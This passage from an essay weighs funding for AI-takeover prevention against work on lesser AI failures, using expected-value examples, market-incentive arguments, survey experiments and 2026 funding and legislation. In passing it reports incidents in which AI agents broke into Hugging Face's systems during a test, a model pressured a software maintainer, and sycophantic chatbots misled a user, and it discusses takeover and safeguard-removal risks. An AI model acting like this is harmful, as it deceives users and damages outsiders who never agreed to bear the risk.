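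A donor with more money shouldn't spend it all on the best project. At a probability of 5%, the first $50 million spent on the control project saves 40,000 lives. If each further $50 million for the same project does half as much good as the last, the next $50 million for control saves only 20,000, so the donor should fund monitoring first, which saves 28,000. After another round of each, the hospital project is as good as any other option. A large donor could therefore fund all three projects while believing that takeover is by far the greatest danger.

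Individuals also have to consider what they are good at. 80,000 Hours says top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of typical ones. A gifted hospital engineer might do more good in hospitals than as a mediocre superintelligence researcher.

### Whether markets will fix lesser failures

80,000 Hours advises asking whether markets or governments will solve a problem anyway. Markets already help to fix many everyday failures, because a coding agent that destroys its customers' data will soon lose customers. Railway and Replit both added safeguards after their accidents without needing a donor's help.

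A donor should count only the harm that would have happened without the donation. If companies would prevent half of the hospital deaths on their own, the hospital project saves 5,000 lives instead of 10,000, and the monitoring project saves 4,000 lives in hospitals instead of 8,000. The best choice then changes at probabilities of 0.25% and 1%, half the original thresholds. This is the best argument for leaving lesser failures to the companies that cause them.

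Its weakness is that companies have an incentive to fix only the failures their customers notice and dislike, and the market can reward failures that customers like. Users' ratings, for example, had encouraged the kind of flattery that misled Allan Brooks.

The incentive is even weaker when the harm falls on people who are not customers. Hugging Face took no part in the test that led OpenAI's agents to attack it, and the software maintainer whom Claude Mythos 5 pressured had no part in the UK exercise. Economists call such costs to outsiders externalities. Suppose a repair costs an AI company $10 million and would prevent $4 million of losses to the company and its customers and $60 million of losses to outsiders. The repair is worth more than six times its cost, but a company that considers only itself and its customers won't pay for it. A law that made the company compensate the outsiders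 would give it a financial reason to make the repair.

Some of the organisations most exposed to other companies' AI are also poorly equipped to protect themselves. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point to schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which often lack the capacity to defend their computers.

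Markets also give companies only a limited incentive to prevent a takeover. A company's owners would lose everything along with everyone else, so they have some reason to prevent one. But they would bear only a tiny fraction of the total loss, and a company that slows down to be careful may lose business to a rival that doesn't. The incentive argument therefore favours existential work over fixing failures that annoy paying customers, but not over preventing disasters like the one at the pesticide plant, where most of the victims weren't customers of anyone involved.

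### Alignment work that sells

Companies also pay for alignment research because it improves their products. In 2022 Christiano argued that people should nevertheless keep alignment distinct from its near-term applications. He welcomed experiments on existing systems, which he thought might help to prevent a takeover later, but he worried that companies would use alignment to train extremely cautious chatbots. Stephen Casper's *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term* quotes a passage in which Christiano feared that frustrated users would come to associate the whole problem with "making AI systems inoffensive", and might then oppose the research that could save their lives.

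Christiano distinguished the technical ability to align AI from the decisions people make with it. Alignment would let developers decide whether a chatbot discusses sex or politics, and different developers could decide differently. As an alignment researcher, he took no side on those choices, but he insisted that nobody should deploy a system with a significant risk of killing everyone.

Casper accepts that a backlash is possible but expects more of it to come from people who work on bias or unemployment. Some have told him that researchers on existential safety seem dismissive of their concerns, which makes them reluctant to help. One commenter replied that an alliance with campaigners on near-term issues could reduce support inside AI companies, because the engineers who build AI often see those campaigners as scolds. Both claims rest on personal impressions.

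A more serious objection is that useful alignment work could bring the danger closer. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of answers people prefer. Christiano began developing the method in the mid-2010s. It made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots, and ChatGPT's success helped start a race to build superintelligence. Nielsen calls such work "market-supplied safety", because companies will pay for it without encouragement.

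Nielsen worries about how much destructive power superintelligence would give to whoever used it, whether or not it escaped human control. A superintelligent system might discover a cheap and easy way to kill most of humanity. An aligned system could refuse to help a terrorist, but people can remove such safeguards. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt's finding that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an openly available model much more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Armies and intelligence agencies would also build versions with fewer restrictions. In Nielsen's view, alignment research would therefore speed up the arrival of dangerous knowledge without stopping its spread, while few people would pay for the protections that markets don't supply.

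Nielsen compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength, which a swimmer needs to reach the Olympics but can overdevelop at the expense of everything else. He doesn't conclude that people should build misaligned AI. He judges a project by whether it makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens the rest of society.

The objection could reverse the ranking of the three projects. At a 10% probability of takeover, the monitoring project saves 48,000 lives in expectation. But if it also made agents so reliable that companies adopted them sooner, and this raised the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, it would cause 80,000 deaths in expectation and do more harm than good. Nobody could measure such a small change in risk, so neither Nielsen nor his critics can settle the matter by calculation.

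History partly supports Nielsen's argument, but it can't show how quickly AI would have developed without human feedback. Christiano thinks developers would have used cruder methods to control their models' behaviour. In 2022, he replied to a similar worry by saying that people who dislike the effects of AI should try to block harmful uses, or AI development itself, rather than research that reduces the risk. His reply works best if blocking is possible. If it isn't, researchers still have to ask whether their work leaves more or less time to prepare.

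### Whether existential concerns distract from present harms

Others object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already causes. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this as an argument with two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, lets AI companies direct public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to make laws about future AI.
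2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues question whether talk of extinction causes these effects. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, while people were discussing extinction, but ChatGPT could have caused both. More investment might also pay for work on present harms. Technology executives signed a well-known 2023 statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but so did many academics, politicians and others who don't share the executives' business interest.

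*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, makes a version of the objection that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, and researchers have only so much time. Preventing existential failures can also conflict with preventing lesser ones. A ban on releasing AI models openly might help keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it could make AI harder for outsiders to examine and help a few companies dominate the market.

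Richards and colleagues don't want research on existential risk to stop. They think extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely and that people would see it coming, partly because an AI would need us to survive until machines ran every mine, power station and chip factory. Until then, they would give it about as much attention as an asteroid strike. This makes sense if they are right about the probability. At one chance in 10,000, the hospital project is the best of the three and far better than the control project, which saves only 80 lives, but at 10% following their advice would be a serious mistake.

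*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concern about one danger from AI doesn't generally displace concern about another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans that June.

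Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how significant each would be.

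The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating. The scale runs from 1 to 5 for capability and from 1 to 10 for the other ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| What people rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
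| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm without consistently reducing their worries about immediate harm. Only the −0.42 result supports the idea that the headlines distract people from immediate harm. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. In June, participants in every group also considered AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

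This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people indifferent to bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about the scarce resources that concern Richards and colleagues. Someone can rate two dangers 9 out of 10, but a parliamentary committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. The experiments did not measure how funders divide their budgets, how lawmakers spend their time, or how years of news coverage affect either. Most of the immediate harms studied were also problems like bias, misinformation and unemployment, so the results don't show whether alarming headlines would make people pay less attention to lesser alignment failures.

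Campaigners who want action against existential risk might even do better by talking about nearer harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce a lasting public movement, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They find that concern about AI rises when messages deal with threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. However, a public worried about jobs won't necessarily support the laws that would prevent a takeover.

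### Working on both

One way to avoid the dispute is to look for work that helps with both kinds of failure. Casper expects techniques and laws for today's AI to be useful later. Engineers who want to make self-driving cars safe have to get them to detect unfamiliar situations and handle them reliably. Those who want to improve video recommendations have to work out what people want rather than what they click on. Laws against discrimination by AI would establish how to define harm and how victims can seek redress. They would also create bureaucracy that can delay a dangerous system.

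The incidents of 2025 and 2026 give some support to the idea that small and large failures can share a cause, since training that rewards high scores seems to have contributed both to flattery and to the break-in at Hugging Face. Research that corrected this fault might therefore reduce both kinds of failure. But precautions against small failures may not prevent large ones. Keeping an agent away from live databases, for example, protects customers from its mistakes but doesn't make it more trustworthy, so it would do little against a superintelligence that could find its own way in.

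In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) would focus less on the AI systems themselves. They favour a broad range of defences in which alignment is only one part, and want resilience to become central. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they criticise those who rely mainly on slowing AI's progress.

Resilience is the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a biological attack. The attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials whether or not the plan came from AI. Restrictions on AI models, by contrast, depend on a single barrier. The best freely available models are only months behind the leading ones, and a cheaper way to train models could suddenly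 make the restrictions useless.

Governments have nevertheless invested little in resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that this is because resilience requires many agencies to pass laws, allocate money and cooperate, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by decree. Their argument is mainly about people who misuse AI, but it also applies to misaligned AI as long as the AI faces the same obstacles as a human attacker.

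Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a superintelligence to overcome every such obstacle, think the only adequate response is not to build one until people know how to make it safe. If they are right about the danger, better hospital software and stronger power grids might save many lives in lesser failures but do almost nothing to prevent an existential one.

Even then, it matters whether a ban could succeed. Suppose four-fifths of the existential danger comes from a superintelligence that no preparation could stop, and that a resilience programme would remove half of the remaining fifth. The programme would cut the total danger by 10%. A successful worldwide ban would remove all of the danger, but a campaign with only a 2% chance of achieving one would cut the danger by 2% on average. The campaign would be the better choice only if its chance of success were above 10%. The programme could also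 help the campaign, because a country that can manage without AI for a while would find it easier to support a ban.

### Where money and laws are going

The largest private donors fund work on both existential risks and other problems. Coefficient Giving, a leading funder of AI safety, has directed about $7 billion to all causes since 2014, according to the technology news site TNW. In November 2026, Coefficient and the foundation Good Ventures announced that they were raising their commitments to global health programmes chosen by GiveWell to a total of $4.5 billion from 2026 to 2028, including $2 billion for expanded work on malaria (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

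Smaller funders specialise more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $34 million in 2025, about 86% of it to work on AI and about 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that the fund planned to give $20–40 million in 2026, that Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million that year, and that the adviser Longview directed over $60 million in 2025. Longview's running total then rose from $89 million at the end of the year to $266 million in June, a pace of about $350 million a year. If all of this goes to AI safety, these three funders would spend nearly ten times as much in 2026 as everyone spent on the worst AI risks in 2020.

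Much more money may follow. TNW reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion for philanthropy, which would provide $37 billion a year if they gave away a tenth annually. Only part of that would go to AI safety, and the amount depends on what AI companies are worth. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted replied that money for AI safety might also matter much less in that case. That is plausible for superintelligence, which would probably be further away, but the AI systems already used in hospitals and banks would still make mistakes.

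It is harder to say how AI companies divide their effort, because research on reward hacking can both improve a product and reduce the risk of a takeover. Nielsen observes that companies spend more on technical alignment as they grow, and that this work has come to dominate AI safety. But it was a small part of the industry's spending when *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* compared the $50 million spent on the worst risks in 2020 with the billions spent on making AI more capable.

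Laws in force or about to take effect mostly aim at harm short of existential catastrophe. California and New York set the threshold for catastrophic risk at dozens of casualties or $1 billion in damage. Kapoor and Narayanan found no concrete federal action, even on widely supported measures such as outside audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, complains that stories about rogue AI express fear without showing how to achieve realistic policy changes. Such stories have at least led to proposed legislation. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that might lead to it. Reason, which opposes the bill, argues in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*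 (November 2026) that it would cover systems already in use. Casar's priority for the next Congress is now a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three other proposals that aim at dangerous models more generally. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a federal regulator that could block such models, but none has become law. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

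The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering both existential and lesser failures. It would let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow, which could delay superintelligence. It would also make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to third parties, so a company whose agents attacked a stranger's computers would have to pay for the damage.
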